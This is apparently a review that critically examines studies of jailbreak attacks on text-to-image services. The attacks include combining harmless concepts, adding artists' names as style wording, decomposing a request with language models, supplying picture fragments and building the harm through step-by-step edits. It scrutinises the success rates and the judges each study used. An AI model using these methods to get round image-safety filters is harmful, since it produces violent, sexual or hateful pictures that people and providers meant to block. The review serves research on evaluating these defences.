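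A low defence rate may therefore partly reflect correct behaviour. If a model has no safety training and draws exactly what people request, its conditional defence rate is the share of its pictures that happen to be harmless. On this reading, fewer than one in a hundred of FLUX.1's pictures would be harmless, which is hard to believe of ordinary pictures of children in arcades.

Zhang and colleagues have the reasonable reply that their prompts describe whole scenes instead of just naming two things. Their example for milk and banana has two hands holding the banana while milk pours out of it. Many viewers would see a sexual joke in that picture but not in a milkshake. The human check was meant to keep pictures of this kind, so the test may contain few pictures as harmless as a milkshake.

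The check may not have worked as intended. LLaVA-Guard was given the supposed harm and the target group before it assessed the image, and it had to describe a violation before it could answer "safe". A person given the same information and instructions might also see harm in a picture they would otherwise find harmless.

The judge has a related weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained it on TwoHamsters, where pictures of single concepts are safe and pictures of the 51 pairs are unsafe, and they describe no step for collecting innocent pictures of the same pairs. A classifier could do very well on such data by labelling every picture that contains both concepts as unsafe, and its conditional defence rates would then be close to zero for every model. The judge's correlation of 0.83 with human ratings does not rule this out, because the rated pictures come from the same set. A more useful test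 would give the judge innocent pictures of children in arcades and count how many it labels unsafe.

Cultural differences make agreement harder. TwoHamsters defines harmful combinations to include those that specific groups would perceive as harmful, and several of its pairs join a religious symbol with food, drink or rubbish. Believers may find such a picture deeply offensive while other people barely notice it. Asking language models to play people from different cultures is an easy way to find candidates, but it cannot replace the judgement of the people concerned. The authors supplied all the human ratings used to build the set, and eight of the nine authors listed on the April version are researchers at one Chinese university.

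Whether a picture is harmful also depends on how it is used. The same image of Notre-Dame on fire can accompany an article about the 2019 fire or spread a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues follow the policies of image services, which have to judge a picture before anyone knows where it will appear. Their labels are defensible as a guide to what a cautious service might want to review, but using them to measure actual harm would overcount it.

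### Harmless pictures with harmless words

Liu and colleagues studied the multimodal pragmatic jailbreak, in which written words replace one of the visual concepts. Their benchmark has 1,400 prompts, of which 500 concern hate speech, 400 physical harm, 300 fraud and 200 pornography. The researchers generated candidate prompts with GPT-4, removed any whose picture or words were harmful on their own, and kept the strongest tenth.

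The experiments covered nine models, all now several generations old. Between 7.4% and 69.1% of the pictures were unsafe, depending on the model. DALL·E 3, the newer of the two commercial models, averaged 68.2%, ranging from 52.4% for pornography to 85.4% for physical harm. These figures cover only the 76.9% of its images that passed OpenAI's filters. If the blocked images count as successful defences, about 52% of all requests to DALL·E 3 led to an unsafe picture.

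Some models again looked safe because they drew text poorly. Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion with built-in safety guidance, had the lowest unsafe rate, but Liu and colleagues found that it got only 3.3% of the requested text right, counting partial matches. DALL·E 3 got 50.4% right. In the hate category, 73.9% of the DALL·E 3 pictures with perfectly spelled text were unsafe, compared with 43.2% of those with completely wrong text.

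Zhang and colleagues argue that their conceptual recombination attack differs from the pragmatic jailbreak, because weak text rendering limits the jailbreak while better composition makes their attack more dangerous. But the two attacks seem alike in this respect, since in both a model has to draw the parts before their combination can do harm.

Models that render text more accurately do not always produce more unsafe pictures, though. Liu and colleagues later tested Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX with a different judge, so these results are not comparable with those for the first nine models. FLUX got more of the text right than Stable Diffusion 3 (63.5% against 59.0%) but produced fewer unsafe pictures (47.4% against 57.0%).

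The physical-harm prompts also fit the definition only loosely. Even when the text was completely wrong, 81.0% of the DALL·E 3 pictures in that category counted as unsafe. The judge may still have been able to read the misspelled text, but some of the prompts ask for scenes with bombs or guns. In those cases much of the harm probably comes from the picture, which many services would not consider harmless on its own.

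GPT-4o judged whether the images were safe, with instructions not to be oversensitive and to think like a regular human. On 482 images that the researchers had labelled themselves, half of them safe, it agreed with the human label 74.3% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed 53.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

GPT-4o's mistakes are difficult to correct for. It wrongly flagged 24.3% of the safe images in the sample. If that rate applied to every model, even one that produced nothing unsafe would score about 24%, but Safe Latent Diffusion scored 7.4%. GPT-4o must therefore wrongly flag a smaller share of safe images from some models than from others, perhaps because illegible writing is easy to dismiss. Small differences in the ranking may come from these errors.

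### Safe prompts that lead to unsafe pictures

*ART* (2024) tests whether people who mean no harm might still receive harmful pictures. It automates the kind of search that volunteers did in *Adversarial Nibbler*. One model takes the latest picture and suggests changes to the prompt, another rewrites the prompt, and the image model draws the result. After 50 rounds, four detectors check whether the prompts are safe. The image model then draws five new pictures from each safe prompt, and six image detectors check them.

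The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL without filters, so their results are also historical. The success rates were 56.25%, 57.87% and 63.31%, respectively. The figure for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a share of all the prompts the system wrote, including those that failed the safety check. Among the prompts that passed, about 64% succeeded.

A prompt counts as a success if any detector flags any of its five pictures, which makes success much easier than in TwoHamsters, where each prompt gets one picture. If the five pictures were independent, a chance of about 19% per picture would produce a 64% success rate. Pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the true chance per picture is probably higher. Even ordinary captions from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, had a 6.27% success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which *ART* attributes mainly to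 sensitive detectors.

The results do not isolate conceptual recombination, because the detectors flag any unsafe content, whether or not it comes from a combination. In the sexual category, the system tended to choose names from Greek mythology and the Bible, which introduce nudity by association. This resembles style hijacking more than combining two harmless objects.

*ART* also gives some evidence on the disagreement about harm. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated 1,105 pictures from *ART*'s safe prompts in the hate category. The Q16 detector flagged 203 of them, and the multi-headed detector flagged 92. *ART* points out that mostly North Americans labelled Q16's training data, while three researchers from Asia labelled the multi-headed detector's. Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because a version of Q16 retrained on labels from the same three researchers still flagged 193 pictures.

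## Experiments on artist names and style wording

The text encoder links an artist's name to the artist's usual subjects as well as the brushwork, and the denoising network learns the same associations in training. If an artist painted mostly nudes, the network reduces its training error by predicting a nude whenever the name appears. The model can separate style from subject only as far as the training data does, for instance because the artist also painted landscapes, or because some captions mention the nudity separately from the artist's name.

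### How subject matter and manner become mixed

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured such an association for nationalities rather than artists. They combined a neutral phrase about the human body with the adjective for each of 50 countries, then searched Stable Diffusion's training data for the 100 images closest to each phrase. For Japan, 90% of the images showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the countries. When they generated 100 images per country with Stable Diffusion, more than 75% of the images for Japan were nudes, compared with an average of 35%.

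The search used CLIP, which also encodes Stable Diffusion's prompts, so an association inside CLIP could have raised both figures. Either way, an ordinary adjective greatly changed how often the model drew nudity, and an artist's name could plausibly do the same.

In *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Liu and Chilton tested style words on VQGAN+CLIP, an early system that is not a diffusion model. It repeatedly adjusts a picture until CLIP scores it as matching the text. They crossed 51 subjects with 31 styles, and two annotators rated the 1,581 pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they conveyed the subject and style. Concrete subjects scored 0.12 points higher than abstract ones in abstract styles, but only 0.05 points higher in figurative styles. This interaction between subject and style was statistically significant, but the 0.07-point difference is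 tiny, and quality ratings cannot show what content a style added.

Liu and Chilton report that "Baroque" brought in ornate mouldings, and that "mola", a Latin American textile art, turned people into something like fish, because a mola is also a fish. "High Renaissance" produced muscled bodies that repeated until the image was a clutter of limbs. The same system produced the pilot images that resembled pornography or self-harm, but one of the two example prompts had "hate" as its subject, so the style may not account for everything unsettling in them. A newer model would probably not confuse the textile with the fish, but a more accurate rendering of an artist's style would not remove the nudity if the artist painted nudes.

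Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, searched for ordinary English words that would push Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures into a chosen style without naming the style. The four styles were animation, oil painting, sketch and watercolour. The test used 100 harmless prompts, with ten images for each prompt and style, and involved neither artists' names nor harmful content.

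Changing the style tended to change the subject too. Replacing words in the prompts raised the share of images in the target style from 3.7% to 10.6% and lowered the share that still showed the original object from 93.2% to 85.7%. When the researchers removed the part of their method that protected the object, 30.1% of images had the target style, but only 68.4% still showed the object.

This could happen even if the model does not link subject and style internally. The search targeted reference pictures of other subjects, so it may have picked up those subjects along with the style. The evaluation also relied on CLIP, which may have failed to recognise some objects in sketches. A companion experiment that targeted objects gives a simpler example of a name affecting content. Adding "deere", as in the manufacturer John Deere, led the model to draw tractors.

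### Prompts without explicit words

Schramowski and colleagues also published I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a collection that researchers often use to test safeguards. They chose 26 search terms for seven kinds of content, including violence, sexual content and self-harm, and entered them on Lexica, a site that stores pictures made with Stable Diffusion. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 real prompts.

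An automatic tool rated only 1.5% of these prompts (about 70) as toxic, but Stable Diffusion 1.4, running without safeguards, produced inappropriate images 39% of the time. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content. Two image detectors classified the images, and Schramowski and colleagues estimate that they wrongly flag roughly 9% of images. If that rate applies to all harmless images and the detectors miss no inappropriate ones, the true figure is about 33%.

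Even 33% is too high an estimate for ordinary prompts. Lexica's search returns pictures that resemble the search term, so the researchers started with prompts that had probably already produced something close to the content they were looking for.

A prompt can describe an injury or a sexual situation without being toxic, so the toxicity figure also doesn't show that 98.5% of the prompts contain no explicit words. In the sample of I2P prompts in *BARRIER* (2026), one prompt describes a medical procedure that has gone wrong and includes a request for something disturbing. Another combines a plain human subject with a string of artists' names, and of the two, only this one looks like style hijacking.

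Schramowski and colleagues don't report how many prompts lack explicit words, and any such count would depend on how "explicit" is defined. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on implicit prompts, the field has no rigorous definition of the term, and people's judgements vary with their culture. For example, the "explicit" set in *ForceForget* (2026) consists of 200 prompts whose text scored at most 0.3 out of 1 for likely unsafe content, and many people would call those prompts implicit.

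Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, come closer to measuring the effect of artists' names. They took 1,334 prompts from five sources, including 200 from I2P, and generated ten images per prompt with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion. The average share of unsafe images fell from 20.9% in version 1.5 to 14.4% in version 2.1 and 11.3% in XL. Art-related prompts with implicit sexual keywords were common in the I2P sample and two of the other sources. Such a prompt may combine an artist's name with a genre and suggestive wording, and the averages do not separate their effects.

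In one example, the prompt contained only the name of an artist known for surreal pencil drawings. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced nude women, version 2.1 produced nude women and disturbing close-ups of faces, and XL produced neither. The prompt specified no subject, so these subjects probably came from the artist's name. Running the same prompt with other artists' names would show how much of the nudity was due to this particular name.

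The result for version 2.1 suggests that filtering the training images only partly solves the problem. Its developer, Stability AI, had removed some adult content before training. Wu and colleagues found that explicit sexual words then produced fewer sexual images, but certain art-related prompts still produced nudes. The filter may have left many artworks in the training data, though the researchers did not test this.

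The improvement in XL is harder to assess from the case studies, because Wu and colleagues chose them only from prompts that produced unsafe images at least half the time in version 1.5 and less than half the time in XL.

*ForceForget* reuses artists' names from that study as triggers for nudity, but pools them with words with sexual connotations and reports one result for both. None of these studies removed the artists' names from I2P prompts and regenerated the images, so it is unknown how much of the 39% comes from the names.

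### Adding style words to harmless subjects

In *Modifier Unlocked*, Liu, Ma and colleagues tested style wording more directly. Their method, MODX, keeps the subject of a prompt unchanged and adds modifiers, words that describe how the picture should look. They collected 717 modifiers, mainly from unsafe images and artworks, and used an automated procedure to choose among them. Of these modifiers, 157 were artists' names. The main experiment had 400 prompts and called for 6,400 images from DALL·E 3, Imagen 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, which are all older models now.

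Half of the prompts had harmless subjects, with ten professions for the explicit category and ten everyday things, such as ships and frogs, for gore. For these prompts, the bypass rate averaged 92%, and an automatic classifier marked 74% of all requested images as unsafe. For prompts with sensitive subjects and disguised wording, the figures were 79% and 53%.

The results for Stable Diffusion 3 are the most informative because it never refused a request, so a lenient filter cannot explain them. With harmless subjects, 60% of its pictures counted as explicit and 65% as gory. Stable Diffusion XL, FLUX and Craiyon also refused nothing, and their rates were between 69% and 93%. The attacks' success on these models must come from what the models drew or how the classifier judged it.

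The experiment did not test the same subjects without modifiers. A plain picture of a ship is unlikely to count as gore, but the classifier may well flag a gloomy painting of a ship that contains no blood. Nobody checked the images by hand. Liu and colleagues argue that automatic measures are more objective, but these measures would still be consistently wrong if the classifier mistakes dark art for gore. Their definition of "explicit" also includes suggestive pictures, so an image can count as a success in that category without showing nudity.

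Some of the modifiers are not harmless either. The published examples include explicit requests for dark or horror art, and a model that produces a gruesome image in response is following the prompt. Artists' names are a better test of style hijacking, and a further experiment tested each kind of modifier separately. The table gives the averages across the four models for harmless subjects, where "success" is the share of requested images that the classifier marked as unsafe.

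| Modifier | Bypass, explicit | Success, explicit | Bypass, gore | Success, gore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist's name | 76% | 53% | 82% | 56% |
| Theme or mood | 92% | 46% | 85% | 52% |
| Art movement | 90% | 28% | 91% | 34% |
| Medium | 92% | 23% | 93% | 32% |
| Trend or platform | 99% | 21% | 91% | 19% |
| All five together | 89% | 68% | 94% | 78% |

Artists' names were the most effective single kind of modifier. When prompts included one, about 70% of the images that got past the filters counted as unsafe. The experiment used only the three top-ranked modifiers of each kind, and the ranking favoured those that CLIP placed closest to the harmful category. The result therefore applies to a few names chosen for their associations, and a randomly chosen artist's name would probably be much less effective.

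The names also had the lowest bypass rates in the table, although one might expect them to have the highest if filters were more lenient towards anything that looked like art. But the table does not give reasons for refusals, and some services have rules against naming living artists, so a refusal may have been unrelated to nudity or gore.

Artists' names alone succeeded far less often with sensitive subjects than with harmless ones: 16% of the time for explicit images and 21% for gore. This is hard to explain, because a sensitive subject should not make success less likely if a name simply adds its usual content to whatever the prompt describes. Perhaps the disguised subjects needed longer descriptions, which weakened the name's influence, but Liu and colleagues do not examine this.

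They also tried the reverse, telling the models to avoid the most common modifiers in their collection. For harmless subjects, this reduced average success by about 20 percentage points, to 53%. On Stable Diffusion 3, the rate fell from 60% to 46% for explicit images and from 65% to 48% for gore. This suggests that the style words themselves contribute to the harm, although more than half of the successes on the four models remained.

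In a test of sensitive subjects on DALL·E 2, the published bypass rate for explicit images is 75% and the published success rate is 88%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because an image has to get past the filters to count as a success, so the success rate cannot exceed the bypass rate.

Liu and colleagues also present a mathematical argument that modifiers can move pictures towards unsafe content. Its central result is

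W₁(D_m, D_nsfw) ≤ C‖l‖ + Δ

where D_m is the distribution of pictures made with a modifier and D_nsfw is the distribution of unsafe pictures. W₁ measures the distance between two distributions, ‖l‖ is the size of the change to the prompt, and C is a constant. Δ is the distance between ordinary pictures and unsafe ones.

The formula sets only an upper limit, which is never less than Δ, the distance without a modifier, so the pictures could move towards unsafe content, away from it or not at all. It would also hold for a modifier such as "cheerful". It shows that a limited change to a prompt has a limited effect on the picture, which is compatible with the attack but gives no reason to expect it to work.

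### Presenting a request as art

A reference to art can also help a request that already seeks forbidden content. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) call this artistic reframing, one of five kinds of attack they wrote by hand. It places unsafe content within references to well-known artworks, sculptures or artistic traditions.

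The researchers report 150 attempts for each attack. Artistic reframing succeeded 62.00% of the time on Gemini, 66.67% on Sora, 69.33% on Grok and 59.67% on Qwen. The Qwen figure would mean 89.5 successes, so the researchers must have used averaging or a different number of attempts there. They do not report how often the same systems accepted a direct request, so the gain from the artistic wording is unknown.

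The headline success rate of 74.47% is for material substitution, a different attack that describes a body as an object made of some harmless material. It comes from tests on Stable Diffusion that counted an attempt as successful if at least one of four images succeeded. On the same measure, artistic reframing scored between 44.12% and 63.41%, depending on which of three safety checkers the researchers used. With one image per prompt, the range was 20.82% to 34.76%. Mustafa and colleagues give an average of 50.25% for the four-image test, but the three scores average 53.58%.

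The definition of success is also unclear. An image must both evade the safety checks and contain restricted content, but the paper does not explain how the three checkers contribute to that verdict. A flag from a checker could be evidence that the content is unsafe or that the attack failed to evade the check.

Mustafa and colleagues attribute the success of artistic reframing to moderation systems that are more permissive towards art. That is plausible, but a reference to a famous nude also prompts the model to draw a nude, so the wording may have made the picture more explicit without changing the filter's behaviour.

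### Telling added content from a lenient filter

An artist's name can therefore raise the success rate in two ways. It can add sensitive content to the picture, or it can make a filter more willing to accept content that would have been there anyway. Let h be the share of requests for which the model would draw a harmful picture with the filters off, and let q be the share of those requests that get through when the filters are on. The share of requests that end in a harmful picture is then

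H = h · q

Write 0 for prompts without the name and 1 for prompts with it. The total change is

H₁ − H₀ = q₀(h₁ − h₀) + h₁(q₁ − q₀)

The first term is the effect of added content, and the second is the effect of a more lenient filter.

Suppose adding a name raises H from 10% to 40%. The model may have drawn harmful pictures for 20% of requests before and 80% after, with the filters letting half of them through each time. Or it may have drawn harmful pictures for 80% of requests both times, with the filters letting 12.5% of them through before and 50% after. A researcher who sees only the final pictures cannot tell which happened.

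An experiment to distinguish them needs four conditions: the same subject with and without the artist's name, each with the filters off and on. An openly available model would suit this because a researcher can switch its filters off and reuse the same starting noise. The subjects should include some that occasionally produce harmful pictures without the name. If pictures of a plain ship are never gory, for example, they can't be used to estimate q₀.

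Several refinements would help:

- Other artists' names, including ones with no sensitive associations, would show whether any name has the same effect.
- Human judges who do not know the prompt should decide which pictures are harmful. A classifier that is itself lenient towards paintings would undercount them and hide part of the effect.
- The judges should also rate severity, since a filter may pass a painted nude because it is less explicit and not because it is a painting.

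Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on targeted styles included unmodified prompts but no harmful content or filters. Wu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's safety checker to score images, not to block them, so their results concern what the model draws. MODX covered both filtered services and models that refused nothing, but the two groups used different models, and every prompt in the main experiment had modifiers.

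The evidence for added content is stronger than the evidence for lenient filters, mainly because of the models that never refused. Liu and colleagues nevertheless explain MODX partly by the tolerance of image filters for certain artistic genres. In their tests, DALL·E 3 refused openly sensitive text after about 2.6 seconds, but often took 7 to 30 seconds to refuse milder wording. The delays suggest that a second check happens during or after generation, but they do not show that this check treats paintings differently from photographs.

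An observation by Schramowski and colleagues does suggest such a difference, though it concerns a safeguard inside the model. Their method steers generation away from a written list of unsafe concepts, including nudity. At its weakest setting, it could suppress nudity in clearly pornographic pictures but might leave it in oil paintings. They attribute this to the strength of the setting, since stronger settings remove more, and do not report separate rates for paintings and photographs.

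## Tests of commercial services and reports from ordinary use

Deng and Chen (2023) ran an early test on live commercial services in *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*. They assembled 100 prompts that asked for violence, gore, crime, discrimination or erotica, about 20 of each, and confirmed that DALL·E 3 and Midjourney V6 consistently refused them. In their "Divide-and-Conquer" attack, language models then restated each request as neutral descriptions of the parts of the scene. OpenAI and Midjourney have since released newer models, so the results are historical, but other researchers still compare their own attacks with this one.

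### Divide-and-Conquer

The table gives the bypass rates, the share of requests that passed the filters, with GPT-4 as the rewriter.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney V6 |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 86% | 80% |
| Gore | 65% | 60% |
| Crime | 92% | 60% |
| Discrimination | 87% | 80% |
| Erotica | 44% | 40% |
| Average | 74.8% | 64% |

Deng and Chen used six language models to rewrite prompts, producing 3,600 in total. The average bypass rate on DALL·E 3 ranged from 46.8% to 76.6% depending on the model, but no model got more than 45% of its erotic prompts through.

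Deng and Chen attribute the low erotic rate to stricter rules for such content, which is plausible. Another possible reason is less thorough rewriting. They say their method did not fully break down the details of gory and erotic scenes, the two categories with the lowest rates on DALL·E 3.

The Midjourney figures come from only 25 prompts, five per category. Midjourney draws four pictures per prompt, so the study has 100 images, but four pictures from one prompt are not independent tests. All the category rates are multiples of 20%, so they are probably percentages of prompts, not images, and the 40% for erotica would then mean two prompts out of five. The average would be 16 out of 25, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 80% even if the 25 were a random sample. Deng and Chen suggest that Midjourney checks prompts more strictly than DALL·E 3, but the sample is too small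 to establish that.

The study's 98% bypass rate comes from a different test, in which Deng and Chen took 180 prompts that had already produced good pictures on DALL·E 3 and submitted each one ten more times. Half of them passed every time, and each passed at least six times, so the filter's decisions were fairly stable but not fixed. Because the researchers had selected prompts that worked, the result does not mean that 98% of new attempts would succeed.

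Divide-and-Conquer is also only partly conceptual recombination. Some of the original scenes contain things that are sensitive on their own, such as guns, and the rewriting both disguises these and splits up the scene. The bypass rates do not separate the two effects.

### Passing the filter without showing the harm

A bypass rate is the share of prompts a service accepts, regardless of what the resulting images show. A rewritten prompt may pass because it has lost its harmful meaning, and the service may then generate a harmless image.

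Deng and Chen checked the pictures only with CLIP, which scored how closely each one matched the original forbidden prompt. For comparison, they scored 100 harmless prompts against their own pictures and got an average of 0.274. Pictures from the repeated prompts scored close to or above this average, but those prompts had been chosen partly for the quality of their pictures. CLIP similarity is also a poor test of harm. A picture of two people standing in a living room shares most of its content with a prompt about a robbery in a living room, so its score can be fairly high even if it shows no robbery.

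In *CogMorph*, Jing, Ying and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how far the two measures can diverge. They applied three older attacks to 500 prompts from I2P. Between 93% and 97% of the altered prompts passed a text filter, but the Q16 image detector judged only 17% to 34% of the results harmful. The high bypass rates are also weak evidence that the attacks work, because automatic tools flag few I2P prompts as toxic even before anyone alters them. Deng and Chen have a better baseline, because the services refused all of their original prompts.

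If Divide-and-Conquer had a similar gap, its success rate would be far below 74.8%. For example, if a third of the accepted prompts produced harmful pictures, about 25% of all attempts would succeed. The true share is unknown because nobody counted the harmful pictures.

CogMorph itself starts with mild or borderline prompts, keeps the main subject, and adds harmful surroundings and details. It resembles conceptual recombination in that the context changes the meaning of the subject, but some of the finished prompts openly describe wounds. Jing and colleagues tested it on 1,176 prompts, and for DALL·E 3 they report several results that are hard to reconcile:

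| Measure on DALL·E 3 | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompt passes the safety filter and the picture has a harm score above zero | 12.17% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker flags the picture | 30.81% |
| Picture scores as more harmful than the one from the original prompt | 56.56% |
| Q16 flags the picture | 73.46% |
| The researchers' own image judge flags the picture | 77.07% |

The 12.17% may be low because it requires the attack to evade a filter, but Jing and colleagues do not explain how that filter relates to the other measures. The 56.56% is less impressive than it sounds, because even if an attack had no effect on harm, the new picture would score higher than the old one up to half the time by chance. Two of the older attacks scored 50.25% and 51.07% on this measure in their tests on Stable Diffusion XL.

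The same researchers designed both the attack and the judge that produced the harm scores, so an outside check matters. They ran one in which people compared pictures made before and after the attack, and people chose the picture made after the attack as more harmful 74.4% of the time. But the pictures came from an open version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, so this check does not confirm the results for DALL·E 3.

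Another CogMorph experiment is relevant to style hijacking because the method also adds unsettling painting styles to the prompt. In a test of self-harm prompts on Stable Diffusion XL, pictures became more harmful 62.67% of the time with a gothic style and 40.81% of the time without it. This agrees with the MODX results, but again only an automatic judge scored the pictures.

### Attacks on newer services

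Yang and colleagues tested their Composable Reassembly Attack (CoRA) on three commercial systems. CoRA breaks a harmful request into harmless-looking visual elements and recombines them over several attempts. They counted an attack as successful only if it produced a harmful picture, which a bypass rate does not require. In the supplement to their paper, they report success rates of 42% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 39% on GPT-Image-1 and 56% on Grok-2-Image. The Divide-and-Conquer attack reached 27%, 38% and 15% in the same tests.

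CoRA's advantage is negligible on GPT-Image-1 (one percentage point) but large on Grok. This suggests that an attack's success depends heavily on the service, so an average over several services would not be very informative.

The automatic detector Q16 checked these pictures for violence, discrimination and self-harm, and GPT-4o checked them for pornography. GPT-4o's instructions defined pornography broadly enough to include clothed people in suggestive poses, so some pictures counted as successful attacks might be no more explicit than those in a fashion magazine.

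Yang and colleagues also say that CoRA mainly targets explicit requests and may work less well in subtle or culturally sensitive cases. TwoHamsters was built around such cases, so we can infer little from CoRA's results about, for example, pictures of a child in an arcade.

In *Benign Inputs, Harmful Outputs*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested multimodal models, which accept both images and text. They gave the models separate harmless-looking pictures of a person, a setting and an object, with a neutrally worded description of the scene. This resembles the merging test that Zhang and colleagues ran on GPT-image-2, but here the text also guides the model towards the harmful scene.

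The researchers used prompts about violence and gore from two collections, one of them Deng and Chen's. The table shows results for the other collection, where Gemini 1.5 Pro classified each picture as harmful or not.

| Service | Direct request | Divide-and-Conquer | Picture fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 20.95% | 12% | 58% |
| Wanx 2.5 | 40% | 56% | 62% |

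The column for direct requests provides a baseline, which the tests of artistic reframing lack. On Wanx, 40% of direct requests already produced harmful pictures, so the fragments added only 22 percentage points. On Gemini, direct requests never worked, so the fragments made a much bigger difference.

The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. For the prompts from Deng and Chen's collection, the fragment attack on Gemini succeeded about 24% of the time when judged by Qwen-VL, 29% by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 53% by Stable Diffusion's safety checker. According to the study's review of earlier work, this checker mainly looks for sexual content and often ignores violence and gore, yet it was, surprisingly, the strictest of the three judges on violent and gory prompts. In the *CogMorph* tests, the same checker was by far the most lenient, flagging 4% to 7% of pictures from open models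 while Q16 flagged 64% to 73%.

Part of the explanation may be that the fragment attack repeats until a safety checker flags a picture as harmful. If the same checker also scores the results, its score will be high partly because the attack stops at the first picture it flags. The two language-model judges are probably more reliable, although neither is a substitute for human judges.

The exact figures are doubtful for other reasons too. The collection in the table supposedly contains 102 prompts, but nearly all the published rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit a sample of 50. On Gemini, the fragment attack and the direct requests also have identical scores, to two decimal places, for both image quality and similarity to the prompt, which looks like a copying error.

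The experiment offers some evidence that the fragments matter in combination. As measured by the safety checker, the success rate on this collection fell from 70% to 28% without the picture of the object, to 44% without the person, and to 52% without the setting, so the description alone cannot account for the whole effect.

All three judges put Divide-and-Conquer's success rate at 0% on Gemini, even with Deng and Chen's own prompts. Google's filters may now block the attack, but it still worked on Wanx in the same test. Researchers also have less reason to make a rival's attack work well than its inventors do. And a provider could have trained a filter on the prompts and some successful rewrites that Deng and Chen had published, in which case the filter might still miss newly written ones.

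*CollageAttack* (2026), an attack closely related to the multimodal pragmatic jailbreak, spreads pieces of text around a scene so that their meaning becomes clear only in the finished picture. In experiments on open and commercial models, it succeeded up to 86.0% of the time, 18.5 percentage points more than the strongest rival attack on the same model. That is the best result on any one model, so the attack may well succeed less often against a typical service.

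### Building a picture in steps

All the attacks described so far seek a harmful picture from one request, even if the attacker tries several versions. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, spread the request over a conversation. The service first makes an acceptable image and then edits it, and the harmful meaning appears only after the last edit.

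The researchers took 150 requests that all four services had refused and turned them into 1,070 sequences of edits. They entered these by hand on the official websites, as an ordinary user would. Three hired annotators judged the results by majority vote, which makes this evidence more trustworthy than evidence from studies that used only automatic judges. The success rates were 54.8% for GPT-4V, 62.3% for GPT-4o, 32.5% for Gemini 1.5 and 27.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

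However, only 19.3% of the test's prompts involve pictures alone, and the others ask for slogans. Some of the slogans are mild, including one about GPT-4 destroying the world, which many people would not consider harmful. The picture-only prompts are the most relevant to conceptual recombination. Their success rates ranged from 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 72% on GPT-4o, so services could differ widely even in the same year.

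The study also compares the attack with other jailbreaks on 50 of the original requests, where the success rates rise to between 60% and 86%. This comparison apparently counts a request as broken if any of its sequences works. That is a reasonable measure for a persistent attacker, but it is different from the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

The outcomes of repeated attempts at the same request are also far from independent. Each request had about seven sequences on average. If each sequence had an independent 27.6% chance of succeeding on Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 90% of requests would succeed at least once in seven attempts. The observed figure was 60%, which suggests that Gemini refused some requests however the researchers divided them.

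Wang and colleagues think the attack works because safeguards focus too much on the latest message and too little on the picture that will result. They took 40 cases that had succeeded on all four services and added an instruction to describe the picture and decide whether it was safe before drawing it. The services then blocked between 93% and 100% of the attacks. This supports their explanation, but the experiment included no harmless requests, so it can't rule out that the instruction made the services refuse those too.

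The study leaves out Midjourney because its safeguards were too weak to need a jailbreak, but Deng and Chen found that Midjourney refused all 100 of their original prompts. The difference could come from the choice of prompts or from changes to the service between the two tests. Either way, calling a service "safe" or "unsafe" means little without specifying the requests and the date.

### Crowdsourced red teaming

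Prompts written by volunteers are closer to ordinary use than automated attacks are. *Adversarial Nibbler* was a public competition in which people looked for prompts that seemed safe but produced unsafe pictures. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition collected 6,105 prompts over four rounds, 3,748 of them unique. The sexual category had eight times as many prompts as the hate category.

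Quaye and colleagues read the participants' own descriptions of what they had done and sorted them into seven strategies. Two of these, coded language and objects that look like something forbidden, appear mostly in deliberate attacks. The researchers think the other five could also occur in normal use:

- vague wording
- words with a double meaning
- negation, where the model draws what the user asked it to leave out
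- references to particular places
- references to particular groups of people

Vagueness was the most common. In the example given, a request for Friday prayers produced only pictures of Muslims, although other faiths also hold Friday services. It is debatable whether this is a harmful stereotype or a sensible guess, but it is a different kind of problem from a picture of gore.

The list does not treat artists' names or combinations of harmless concepts as separate strategies. An artist's name chosen for its associations might fall under coded language, and a combination might fall under several headings or none. The collection therefore gives no count of either attack, though the competition did turn up examples of artists' names used this way.

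Quaye and colleagues then chose 1,000 of the prompts, 250 for each of four kinds of harm, and had language models write 27,650 variations. They tested these on DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, all old models. On average, NudeNet flagged 31% of the pictures as unsafe, Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 36% and Q16 flagged 12%.

NudeNet detects nudity, but only a quarter of the original prompts were in the sexual category. If the average covers all the prompts, NudeNet must have flagged pictures from other categories too. Some of these may have contained nudity that the prompts did not mention, as in style hijacking, and others may have been false alarms. Someone would have to inspect the flagged pictures to find out.

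Even with a perfect detector, these figures would not measure how often users receive harmful pictures, because the participants were looking for failures and the variations imitate prompts that had already caused them. Estimating that rate would require a random sample of real requests, the vast majority of which cause no trouble. A service's operator is best placed to collect such a sample.

### Responses from providers

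Providers can react quickly when a failure becomes public. Wang and colleagues mention in their editing study that Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced many biased and historically inaccurate pictures. That failure involved neither conceptual recombination nor style hijacking, and suspending a whole feature every time researchers find a gap would be too drastic.

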